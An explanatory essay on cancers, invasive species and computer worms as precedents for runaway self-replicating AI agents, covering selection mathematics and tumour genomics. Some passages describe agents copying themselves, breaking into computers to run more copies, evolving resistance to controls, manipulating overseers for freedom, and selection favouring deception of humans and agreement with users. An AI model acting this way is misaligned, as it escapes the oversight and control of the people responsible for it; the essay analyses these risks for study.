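# Cancers, Invasive Species and Computer Worms as Precedents for Runaway AI Agents

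## Runaway replicators and the argument from precedent

Cancers, invasive species and computer worms all spread by making copies that make further copies, and all three have done great damage without planning to. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite them as precedents for runaway AI agents. An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions and memory that let it act over many steps, for example to write and run a program or to manage an inbox. These researchers argue that if such agents come to copy themselves, they could end up holding a dominant share of computers, markets or other resources without any agent aiming for that.

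A cancer starts with a cell that has lost the normal limits on its division. Its descendants inherit the defect, and some pick up further changes that help them divide faster or survive longer. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) compared tumours with healing wounds. In both, some cells begin to divide faster than usual. Division slows again once a wound has healed, but in a tumour that feedback has broken down and the fast-dividing cells crowd out the normal ones.

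An invasive species is one that people bring, on purpose or by accident, to a new region, where it spreads and does damage. A familiar example is the cane toad, which sugar-industry scientists released in Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in the cane. It has since spread across much of Australia's tropical north, where its poison kills native predators that try to eat it.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. The graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released the best-known early worm in November 1988, and it clogged thousands of computers on what was then a small internet. The worm, unlike Morris, had no intentions. It ran a fixed set of instructions on each machine it reached, and each new copy ran the same instructions again.

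### Replicators and selection

A *replicator* is anything whose copies can give rise to further copies. It may copy itself, as a cell does, or be copied by a host, as a virus is. *Runaway spread* is growth in the number of copies that continues against the wishes or beyond the control of those it affects. *Heritable variation* means differences between copies that are passed on to their own copies, and *selection* is a change in the make-up of a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. *Foresight* means choosing actions by representing their future results, as a chess player does. Tumours, invasive species and worms spread without using foresight, even when a person with foresight wrote the worm or introduced the species.

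Philosophers of biology also use the term *interactor*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines as a thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to be copied more than others. In the simplest biological case, the gene is the replicator and the animal is the interactor. The distinction applies easily to software, where the replicator may be a file of instructions that passes from copy to copy, and the interactor is the running agent that succeeds or fails.

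Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea:

1. Individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
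3. Fitness is heritable: a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring.

These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin noted that inheritance could be cultural, so long as the correlation between parents and offspring holds, and that the same logic applies to molecules, cells and whole populations. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use, because the faster strain makes up a rising share of the total.

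How fast a variant replicates depends as much on its environment as on the variant itself. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules. With a chemical inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

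Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the three conditions to AI. Agents may differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. Developers build new agents by customising old ones, and agents may imitate or design other agents. Agents that are more accurate, efficient or adaptable will tend to propagate. But Hendrycks loosens the third condition, calling it retention and requiring only that each iteration resemble the one before, not that it be a copy. Hendrycks therefore counts web browsers as an example of evolution, because rivals adopted the features of successful browsers. The looser condition is much easier to satisfy, but less follows from it, since most markets in which firms imitate each other's products would meet it and few of them run out of control.

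### Growth, selection, dominance and harm

A replicator population can grow fast, be under selection, become dominant or do harm. These are easy to confuse, but any one can occur without the others, so evidence for one does not establish the rest. *Dominance* here means holding a large share of the available hosts, space or resources.

A population of replicators grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy, even without selection. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) considers a language model that makes exact copies of its own *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Because the copies have no heritable differences for selection to work on, Hintze concludes that such a replicator cannot evolve however fast it multiplies. This holds within a single lineage, but if copies of two different models spread side by side, exact copying preserves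 the difference between them, and the faster one makes up a growing share of the population, as the faster strain does in Lewontin's broth.

Selection does not require growth. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept a population of 20 agents answering arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. One version of the market charged agents for every token (a short chunk of text) they produced. By the end, the leading lineage in that version made up 93% of the population on average, and in eight of ten runs every surviving agent descended from one founder. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although this market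 neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, because shorter answers cost less and were also less accurate.

Foresight cannot explain that result, because the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Some of the concentration can also arise by chance, without selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and replaced agents at random in a control condition, the leading lineage still grew from one agent in twenty to 32% of the population. A large share is therefore weak evidence of an advantage unless it is compared with a baseline like this one.

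In nature, organisms often do harm without becoming dominant. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that an organism can do damage without superior intelligence. Their example, given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their work, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which manipulates and exploits its mammalian hosts. The philosopher Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. A commenter on Boudry's newsletter extends the point to software, noting that worms and viruses have circulated since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet.

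Conversely, a replicator can become dominant without causing harm. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They still replicate and carry their own genome (Rainey, 2023). They are present in almost every animal cell, and animals depend on them.

### What there is to copy in an AI agent

An agent has four parts that could pass from copy to copy, and they differ enormously in size.

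| Part | What it is | To copy it | To run or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | A file of tens of gigabytes to more than a terabyte | Data-centre chips, for the more capable models |
| Surrounding software | The program that connects the model to tools, files and networks | An ordinary software installation | An ordinary computer |
| Instructions | Text that sets the agent's task, rules and persona | A few small text files | Access to a model |
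| Memory | Notes and records from earlier work | Text files, sometimes a database | Access to a model |

Running a model takes more specialised hardware than storing a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. At about four bits each, they take up roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive, but the hardware listed for running the model is a Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips. Smaller models need less. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study of self-copying agents, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on one data-centre chip and a model with 122 billion on two.

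Agents that rely on closed models face a different limit. Air and colleagues note that models such as Claude and GPT, which users reach only through the developer's service, cannot transfer their own weights. An agent built on one of them can spread its software and text, but all its copies must send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse their requests.

The text is small by comparison. In OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, a single folder holds the operating instructions, the persona, the long-term memory, a daily log and a set of skills. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documentation, a user can move all this to a new machine by cloning the folder and pointing the program at it. By default, OpenClaw loads at most about 60,000 characters of the main startup files into a session, around one 25-millionth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. The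 documentation also tells users to keep passwords and access keys out of the folder, so a copied folder does nothing until a person or another program connects it to a model.

Heritable variation is also easiest to produce in an agent's text. Changing a sentence in an instruction file takes seconds, and every later copy of that file carries the change. Producing a varied copy of a large model requires further training, and Hintze estimates that when one model has to teach another from its own output, this takes billions of tokens and days of computing time. An agent can also pass its notes on what worked directly to its copies, which biological inheritance mostly doesn't allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after the naturalist who believed that animals pass on traits acquired during life.

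Selection among agents can therefore act on instructions and memory long before anyone copies a model's weights. Access to models and chips limits how much their numbers can grow. Hintze expects the secret spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because storing and running it takes so many computing resources, but better hardware and algorithms may change this.

### The argument in premises

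The argument from precedent can now take a more exact form:

1. Replicators without foresight have spread widely and done large harm.
2. Copying, heritable variation and weak controls made this possible.
3. Populations of AI agents have these features, or will have them.
4. So AI agents could reach a harmful dominance without any of them planning it.

Few people dispute the first premise. Boudry, who thinks the danger from evolving AI is overstated, accepts that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. But the premise is about harm, while the conclusion is about harmful dominance, so an example like rabies supports the premise without supporting the conclusion.

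The second premise lumps together copying, heritable variation and weak controls, which have different effects. If controls are weak, a worm can cause an outbreak by sending out identical copies of itself, without any heritable variation. Variation matters more once people try to stop the spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. On that view, weak controls let a population spread and also favor descendants that are better at escaping control.

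Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, particularly over who decides what gets copied. Under *human-controlled selection*, people choose which variants to copy, as breeders do with dogs, whereas under *autonomous selection*, variants spread by their own success in an open environment, as weeds do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call these the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in their paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*; Boudry speaks of domesticated and feral AI. The precedents bear most directly on autonomous selection. The argument's conclusion is about what could happen, and includes no probability or date.

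In a better-known argument for AI catastrophe, a capable agent with some goal works out that money, computing power and freedom from being switched off would help achieve it, and so tries to get them. This argument assumes that AI systems can have lasting goals of their own. Boudry doubts this, and holds that current systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. The argument from precedent doesn't need the assumption, since tumours spread without wanting anything.

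Writers often mix the two arguments. Hendrycks argues that selfish behaviour needs no selfish intent, and gives the example of a parasitic fluke that drives ants up blades of grass, where grazing animals will eat them. But his future scenario includes agents that purposefully manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom. Such manipulation requires foresight, which flukes, tumours and worms lack, so they are not precedents for it.

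In 2023, Hendrycks argued from natural selection in general and Rainey from viruses and invasive organisms, though Rainey added that AI systems were not yet Darwinian. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew the comparison with pests and microbes that evolve resistance. Boudry objected that today's AI systems have always been under human control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves, and called for regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

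## The mathematics of unplanned spread and selection

Copying, heritable variation and weak controls, the causes given in the argument's second premise, each have a standard mathematical model. Most of the models come from the study of family names, genes and infections, but they apply to anything that makes copies of itself, whether or not it has aims. The numbers that go into the models differ from case to case.

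### Why a growing population can still die out

The simplest model of spread is the *branching process*, which Francis Galton helped develop in the nineteenth century to explain why aristocratic surnames disappear. Each copy produces a random number of new copies, independently of the others, and then drops out. A copy that stays active counts as one of its own offspring. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies per copy. Starting from one founder, the expected number of copies after t generations is R to the power t, so R = 2 gives 2, 4, 8 and so on.

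If R is below 1, the line is certain to die out. If R is above 1, the expected number grows without limit, but a particular line can still fail because its first few members happen to leave no copies. To find the chance of failure, call it p. The founder's line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring does, which for a founder with three offspring has probability p × p × p. Averaging over the possible numbers of offspring gives an equation for p. For offspring numbers that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent random events, Breban (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, gives it as

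p = exp[−R(1 − p)].

With R = 1.1, p is about 0.824, so a single founder establishes a lasting line about 18% of the time. The probability that ten founders all fail is 0.824¹⁰, or about 0.14, so at least one succeeds about 86% of the time.

These odds depend on how unevenly offspring are distributed as well as on their average number. In another standard model that Breban discusses, each infected person infects others at a steady rate until recovering at a random moment, and the chance of extinction from one founder is 1/R. With the same R of 1.1, one founder succeeds 9% of the time and ten founders 61%. The chances are lower because more copies leave no offspring and a few leave many.

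Spread in real outbreaks can be far more uneven than in either model. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) put R at 2 to 3 and found that about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of the spread. With R = 2.5 and that degree of unevenness, a single case starts a lasting outbreak about 14% of the time, compared with 89% for Poisson offspring with the same R.

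King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, add that when an uneven outbreak takes off, its early growth can be faster than expected from R alone, which inflates early estimates of R. People also tend to record the outbreaks that took off and miss the ones that died out, so a history of famous outbreaks is a poor guide to how often a new replicator succeeds.

### When R changes with the size of the population

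No population grows exponentially for ever. As copies fill the available hosts, more of their attempts reach hosts that are already occupied, and R falls. The *logistic* equation is the simplest description of this:

growth rate = rN(1 − N/K).

N is the number of occupied hosts, K is the total number of hosts, and r is the growth rate per copy when almost all hosts are free. N follows an S-shaped curve that is almost exponential at first, steepest when half the hosts are occupied, and flat near K. Researchers have fitted such curves to the spread of both infections and computer worms.

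Early growth is easy to misjudge. King and colleagues imagine filling an Olympic swimming pool by starting with one drop of water and doubling the number of drops every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but at five minutes it is only about 1.5% full. A low count is therefore little help in estimating how much time remains, unless one also knows the doubling time.

R can also rise with numbers, if copies help each other. In ecology, a population has a strong *Allee effect* if it shrinks when it is below some critical size and grows when it is above it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to agents that break into computers to run more agents. In each interval, the group loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example through detection or expired credentials. If the group's attempt to gain access succeeds, it adds κ new agents per existing agent.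 The population grows when the chance of success is greater than μ/κ.

If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so there is no critical size above which the group starts to grow. Pooling their work makes the chance rise with their number. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group needs a 20% chance of success to grow, and a group of 16 agents has a 10% chance. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%, so groups of 16 shrink but groups larger than about 463 grow, even though no individual agent is more capable.

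The threshold of 463 agents depends heavily on the assumed benefit from collaboration. Halving the parameter that sets this benefit raises the threshold to about 13,400, and doubling it lowers the threshold to about 86. The model also leaves out computer shortages and any tendency for larger groups to attract more attention, both of which would slow growth. Crawley and Tanaka present it as a toy theory and write that it does not establish whether current agent populations are near a threshold. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that testing a few agents shows how thousands would behave.

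### Resupply

A population can also persist with R below 1, if new copies keep arriving from somewhere else. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes this with the recurrence

U(t+1) = bU(t) + F.

U(t) is the number of unauthorised copies in generation t, b is the average number of successors per copy, and F is the number of new arrivals per generation. If b is below 1, each arrival's line of descendants eventually dies out. If b is 0.5, the chance that a line survives ten generations is less than one in a thousand.

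The population as a whole persists even though each individual line dies out. With F = 10 and no copies at the start, it grows to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and levels off at F/(1 − b), which is 20. At that level, ten copies come from the previous generation and ten from outside. An observer who counted only the total might therefore conclude that the copies were sustaining themselves. Following only individual lines might also mislead, by suggesting that the whole population would disappear without intervention.

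Reducing the number of arrivals and reducing b require different measures. Halving the arrivals to 5 halves the population to 10, while halving b to 0.25 reduces it only to about 13. Even if no arrival left a successor, each generation would still contain ten copies. Cadotte also considers a growing source, such as an authorised population of agents from which a small fraction escape. The unauthorised population eventually grows at the same rate as the authorised one, even though each unauthorised copy leaves fewer than one successor on average.

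Each arrival also brings another chance of a change that raises R above 1, which is one reason repeated introductions matter in the study of invasive species. Suppose that in Breban's model of a poorly spreading infection, one case in a thousand mutates before recovery into a form with R = 2. If the original form has R = 0.5, each arriving case has about a one in 1,000 chance of starting a lasting epidemic. With ten arrivals per generation, the chance that at least one does so within a hundred generations is about 63%. If the original form has R = 0.9, each arriving case's chance is about one in 200, because each chain of infection lasts longer and includes more cases that could mutate.

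### How a faster variant takes over

Suppose that one copy in a million belongs to a variant that grows 10% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of the variant to the others rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the variant takes about 145 generations to reach half the population. It stays below 1% for about the first 97 generations, then takes about as long again to go from 1% to 99%.

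The calculation depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, so the result is the same whether the common type has R = 2 and the variant 2.2, or the common type has R = 0.9 and the variant 0.99. Both types are declining in the second case, so selection can be strong in a shrinking population. The 145 generations would take about two days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, and 12 years for software that someone copies once a month.

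The calculation ignores chance, which matters most while the variant is rare. In a population of constant size, the average copy leaves one successor, so the variant has R = 1.1. If it starts as a single copy, it has the same chance of dying out as the lone founder above, about 82% with Poisson offspring. A favourable change may therefore have to arise several times before it spreads.

### The Price equation

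The geneticist George Price found a general way to write down how selection changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is any measurable trait, and w is a copy's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average. The first term, the covariance of fitness and trait, represents selection and is positive when copies with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness. It covers any change during transmission, such as copying errors or deliberate edits.

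A trait can covary with success without causing it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on a small language model by treating its possible answers as the population and each training step as a generation. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each prompt. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The researchers controlled selection by setting the reward, but it still spread a trait they had not chosen, agreement with the user, because agreement was correlated with being right. Estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the rise in agreement.

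Price's equation can also separate selection between groups from selection within them. Gardner shows that the covariance splits into the covariance between a group's average trait and its average fitness, plus the average of the covariances inside the groups. These two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose that copies run in groups that share computing power, and that "heavy" copies take more than an equal share and waste part of it. Within any group, a heavy copy leaves more successors than a light one, but every copy leaves fewer in a group with many heavy ones.

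| Heavy copies in the group | Successors per light copy | Successors per heavy copy | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.40 |

If every group starts half heavy, the groups don't differ, so the between-group term is zero. The within-group term is +0.07, so the heavy share rises from 50% to 57% in one generation. If the pattern in the table continues, the heavy copies eventually take over, and the groups then grow by a factor of 1.17 per generation, about half the 2.33 for groups of light copies. Selection produces this slower growth without any copy having to aim for it. Selection among the cells of one body works in the same way when it favours a tumour.

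If half the groups instead start 20% heavy and half 80% heavy, the heavy share still rises within each group. But the mostly light groups grow faster, which makes the between-group term −0.06, and the heavy share of the whole population falls from 50% to 48.6%. The way a population divides into groups can therefore decide whether a harmful trait spreads. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) worked out the same two terms for cooperators that die helping others. These cooperators persisted only when the population split into groups so small, about 1.5 individuals on average, that most contained a single type.

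Price's equation is true by definition of its terms, and Gardner stresses that it does not predict what a population will do. The fitnesses have to come from measurement or a more specific model. The covariance between a trait and fitness can also arise by chance, as it did in the random-replacement control of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

### Inheritance, design and copying errors

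If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the second term of the Price equation is zero, and average fitness can only rise or stay level. Biologists call this result Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. It fails once copying introduces enough changes, and AI systems that write their own successors could introduce very large ones.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. Each program designs successors that may have little in common with it, and people decide how much computing power each design gets. Fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall toward zero, because programs can keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it also has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

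Harris then assumes that people allocate computing power partly by their own impressions, so deceiving them increases a program's fitness. The population evolves toward both capability and deception. The model describes selection alone, because it excludes AI systems communicating with each other or adjusting their designs in response to what people do. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, which are harder to game than human judgment.

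Copying errors limit what selection can keep. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains this with two types. Selection favors the type with the higher product of fitness and the share of its copies that are accurate. If the fitter type makes too many errors, the less fit type replaces it. The error rate at which this happens is the *error threshold*. For example, a variant that grows 10% faster than an error-free rival keeps its lead only while fewer than about 9% of its copies lose the advantage.

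The chemist Manfred Eigen, who worked out the theory in 1971, saw the error threshold as a limit on the length of a message that selection can maintain. If any single error destroys a 10% advantage, an error rate of one per thousand characters allows a message of about 95 characters, and one per million allows about 95,000. But the threshold depends on how fitness varies from one sequence to another, according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005). Most studies assume one best sequence and no fatal errors, which is unrealistic for living things and probably for software too.

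A population can keep growing after it crosses the error threshold. In one of Bull and colleagues' examples, the fitter type leaves three copies and the other type leaves two, but the fitter type is twice as prone to error. The fitter type loses out when half its copies are faulty. At that point each type still leaves 1.5 accurate copies, so the population keeps growing without the fitter type. The population goes extinct only when every type leaves fewer than one accurate copy of itself.

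Computers copy files almost perfectly, so an agent that clones its own folder stays far below any error threshold, but exact copying produces no new variants. If a language model rewrites the instructions for every new copy, a substantial share of the copies may lose whatever made the parent successful. Agents could instead copy most files exactly and edit a few, which would preserve what made the parent successful and still produce variation.

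### Partial control and resistance

Controls that remove some variants more readily than others select for the variants that are harder to remove. Suppose a population has a million susceptible copies and one resistant copy. In each generation, a control removes 99% of the susceptible copies and half of the resistant ones, and every survivor leaves three copies. So R is 0.03 for the susceptible type and 1.5 for the resistant type.

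| Generation | Susceptible copies (expected) | Resistant copies (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 7.6 |

For four generations the control looks like a complete success, as the total falls from a million to about six. From then on the population grows by half each generation despite the control, and it returns to a million about 34 generations after the start. If the control had removed half of both types, the total would never have fallen, but resistant copies would have remained one in a million.

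These are averages, and the line of a single resistant copy often dies out. The copy has a 50% chance of being removed in the first generation. By generation four, its line has died out in about 60% of cases and has about 13 members on average in the rest. The chance that the line lasts indefinitely is 38%. With ten resistant copies at the start, the chance that at least one line lasts is over 99%. A control that removed more than two-thirds of the resistant copies would bring their R below 1 as well, and both types would die out.

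Biologists call this kind of recovery *evolutionary rescue*. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) derives the U-shaped curve of population size and compares rescue by existing variants with rescue by new ones. In the example, the susceptible copies make only about 31,000 new copies before they vanish. At a mutation rate of one in a million, those would include 0.03 new resistant copies on average, so almost all the danger comes from the resistant copy that was there at the start. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013) found the predicted curve in bacteria, with rescue more likely in larger and more diverse populations.

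The example leaves out competition between the two types. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) includes it in a model of drug resistance in patients. A stronger dose leaves fewer susceptible microbes to produce resistant mutants, but it also removes the competitors that had kept resistant microbes rare. The risk of resistance is greatest at some intermediate dose, so the best choice is either the strongest dose the patient can tolerate or the weakest that works. Which is better depends on the model's parameter values, and a small change in them can reverse the answer. The same trade-off would arise for software only if susceptible and resistant copies competed for the same machines or accounts.

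### What the models assume

These calculations all make simplifications, some of which may overstate the spread and others understate it. The branching process treats copies as independent, so it ignores both crowding and collaboration. Most of the examples hold R fixed, although defenders usually change their methods during an outbreak. None of the models includes defenders who notice the spread and patch machines, revoke passwords or cut off access to a model. The models also leave out copies that plan around these measures, as agents capable of foresight might. With such agents, R would depend on what each side expected the other to do.

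Small errors in the inputs also grow with time. With R = 1.05, one founder leads to an expected 130 copies after a hundred generations, and with R = 1.15, to more than a million. If an estimate of 1.1 could be off by 0.15 in either direction, we can't tell whether the population will grow or die out. R also depends on both the replicator and its environment. King and colleagues estimate R for measles at 12 to 18, depending on the population it spreads in.

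The mathematics supports the argument from precedent by giving the conditions for spread and selection, but it can't be used on its own to estimate the probability that real AI agents meet them. That estimate would require measuring how often agents copy themselves, how long the copies last, how faithfully they inherit their parents' traits and how many new agents people release.

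## Clinical and genetic evidence on tumours

Of the three precedents, tumours are the best measured. A dividing cell passes its mutations to both daughter cells, so researchers can use the DNA in a tissue sample to work out which lineages grew and roughly in what order. Biologists also know a good deal about the controls that normally stop cells from multiplying, and can often tell which ones have failed in a given cancer.

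### How tissues limit cell division

The human body has about 30 trillion cells, many of which could in principle start a cancer. In *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, Bertolaso and Dieli (2017) note that the average person still gets cancer less than once in a lifetime, and attribute this to several layers of control.

| Control | In healthy tissue | Common means of escape |
|---|---|---|
| Growth signals | A cell divides only when it receives chemical signals from other cells | A mutation jams the cell's own growth switch on, or the cell stops responding to stop signals |
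| Programmed death | A cell with damaged DNA stops dividing or dies | The cell loses p53, a protein that triggers both responses |
| Limit on divisions | The ends of the chromosomes shorten with each division, until the cell stops dividing | The cell turns on an enzyme that rebuilds the ends |
| Tissue structure | A few stem cells do the long-term dividing, and their descendants specialise and die | Cells go on dividing instead of specialising, and grow outside their normal place |
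| Immune surveillance | Immune cells check protein fragments on each cell's surface and kill abnormal cells | The cell loses the molecules that display the fragments |

A growing tumour also needs a blood supply, which it gets by releasing signals that make nearby vessels branch.

Tissue structure does more to limit the spread of mutations than its place in the table suggests. The lining of the colon consists of millions of tiny glands, each with a few stem cells at the bottom. The stem cells' descendants move up the gland and fall off within about a week, taking any new mutations with them. A mutation that arises in a stem cell can last, but *Clonal biases dictate availability of colonic cancer driver mutations for transformation* describes two further obstacles to its spread. The mutant cells must first displace the other stem cells in their gland, and the gland must then split into more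 glands.

The surrounding tissue can restrain even cells that carry cancer mutations. In *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, the philosopher of biology Germain cites an experiment in which researchers transplanted the nuclei of melanoma cells into egg cells and obtained living mice, some of whose tissue descended from the melanoma. The mice were very prone to cancer, so the mutations still mattered, but they were not enough to make every cell that carried them cancerous.

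Tumours usually escape the controls one at a time. In the colon, the process often begins with the loss of the gene APC, and then a small polyp forms. A mutation in the growth gene KRAS lets the polyp enlarge. The loss of p53 tends to come late, around the time the polyp becomes a cancer.

### Several changes in one lineage

Scientists had proposed that cancer develops in several steps before they were able to sequence genes. In 1954, the statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll examined death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. For many types, the death rate rose with about the sixth power of age, so doubling a person's age multiplied their risk of dying from that cancer in a given year by about 64 (2⁶).

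Armitage and Doll explained the curve with a model in which a cell becomes cancerous only after n rare changes in a fixed order, each with a small, constant chance per year. The chance that a cell has undergone all n changes by age t is then proportional to tⁿ, and the rate at which new cancers appear is proportional to tⁿ⁻¹. A sixth-power curve therefore implies seven changes.

The curve doesn't establish how many changes a cancer needs, however. In 1957 the same two researchers showed that two changes could produce much the same curve if cells with the first change multiplied exponentially before the second occurred. Multiplication shortens the wait because the second change can strike any cell in the *clone*, the group of cells descended from one cell. A change that strikes one cell in a million each year would take a million years on average to hit a particular cell, but only about a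 year to hit some member of a clone of a million cells. Multiplication also answers an objection that Germain reports, that at known mutation rates no single cell lives long enough to collect all the mutations a cancer needs.

In 1976, the pathologist Peter Nowell gave an explicitly evolutionary account of cancer in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*. He argued that most tumours descend from a single cell, that their cells are genetically less stable than normal ones, and that selection among the resulting variants produces increasingly aggressive lineages. His evidence was mostly abnormal chromosomes seen under the microscope. He also expected treatment to fail in many patients because a resistant variant would take over.

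### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

If cancers develop through rounds of mutation and expansion, healthy tissue should contain many clones that have been through only the first round. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, looked for such clones in nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75 with no known oesophageal disease. They cut about 17 square centimetres of the oesophageal lining, which looked normal under the microscope, into 844 pieces and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each.

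The study measured selection by comparing two kinds of mutation. Some mutations alter the protein that a gene encodes, while silent mutations leave it unchanged and so rarely affect the cell. Silent mutations therefore show how many clones reach a detectable size by chance. If protein-altering mutations are more common than expected from the number of silent ones, they have probably helped their clones to grow. In the gene NOTCH1, mutations that cut the protein short were more than 50 times as common as expected, and 14 of the 74 genes showed clear positive selection.

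NOTCH1 normally helps cells in the lining stop dividing and specialise. Clones with NOTCH1 mutations covered 1–6% of the lining in the three donors under 40 and roughly 30–80% in five of the six older donors.

A mutant lineage can take over most of an organ's lining without causing cancer, and the mutants that spread most widely aren't the most dangerous ones. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* found NOTCH1 mutations in 81% of 86 samples from six donors, and found that losing the gene impairs tumour growth. NOTCH1 mutations occur in only about 10% of cancers that develop from the oesophageal lining. Mutations in TP53, the gene for p53, occur in more than 90% of those cancers but in only 5–10% of the normal lining on average, which suggests that the cancers mostly start from the smaller TP53 clones.

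Nine donors are too few to show how much people differ. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) analysed cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers sent by post. The sequencing method made fewer than five errors per billion DNA letters, so it could detect a mutation from a single molecule. The swabs contained more than 62,000 *driver* mutations, which help a clone to grow, in 46 genes. In older volunteers, 10–20% of the cells carried one. Most of the clones were tiny, and 95.5% of the mutations were found in only one molecule.

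The larger sample also revealed selection against some mutations. In 17 genes that cells need to survive, mutations that cut the protein short were about 31% rarer than expected by chance, presumably because cells with those mutations died or were outcompeted. In most other genes, Lawson and colleagues found that mutations accumulated with little sign of selection either way.

Which mutant cells outcompete their neighbours depends on the condition of the tissue. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes mouse experiments in which low doses of radiation favoured oesophageal cells without p53, whereas healthy young tissue did not. *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer* reports that in people, mutant clones appear in the oesophagus from early childhood, and that drinking alcohol greatly speeds up their expansion.

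### Selection inside tumours

A single biopsy gives a misleading picture of a tumour, because a mutation found in every cell of one region may be absent from the next. For this reason, the British study TRACERx, which follows people with operable lung cancer, samples several regions of each tumour. *The Emerging Importance of Tumor Genomics in Operable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that, in the study's first 100 patients, single samples would have made 76% of the mutations confined to part of a tumour look as if every cell had them.

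Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, analysed 1,644 tumour regions from 421 patients and reconstructed family trees for 401 tumours. On average, a tumour had 4.2 driver mutations that all its cells shared, in the trunk of its tree, and 2.8 in the branches. In adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer in the study, 22 of 40 frequently mutated cancer genes showed positive selection in the branches, so selection had continued after the tumour formed. Separate branches of the same tumour sometimes acquired the same kind of change independently, including 14 cases in which they gained extra copies of the growth gene MYC.

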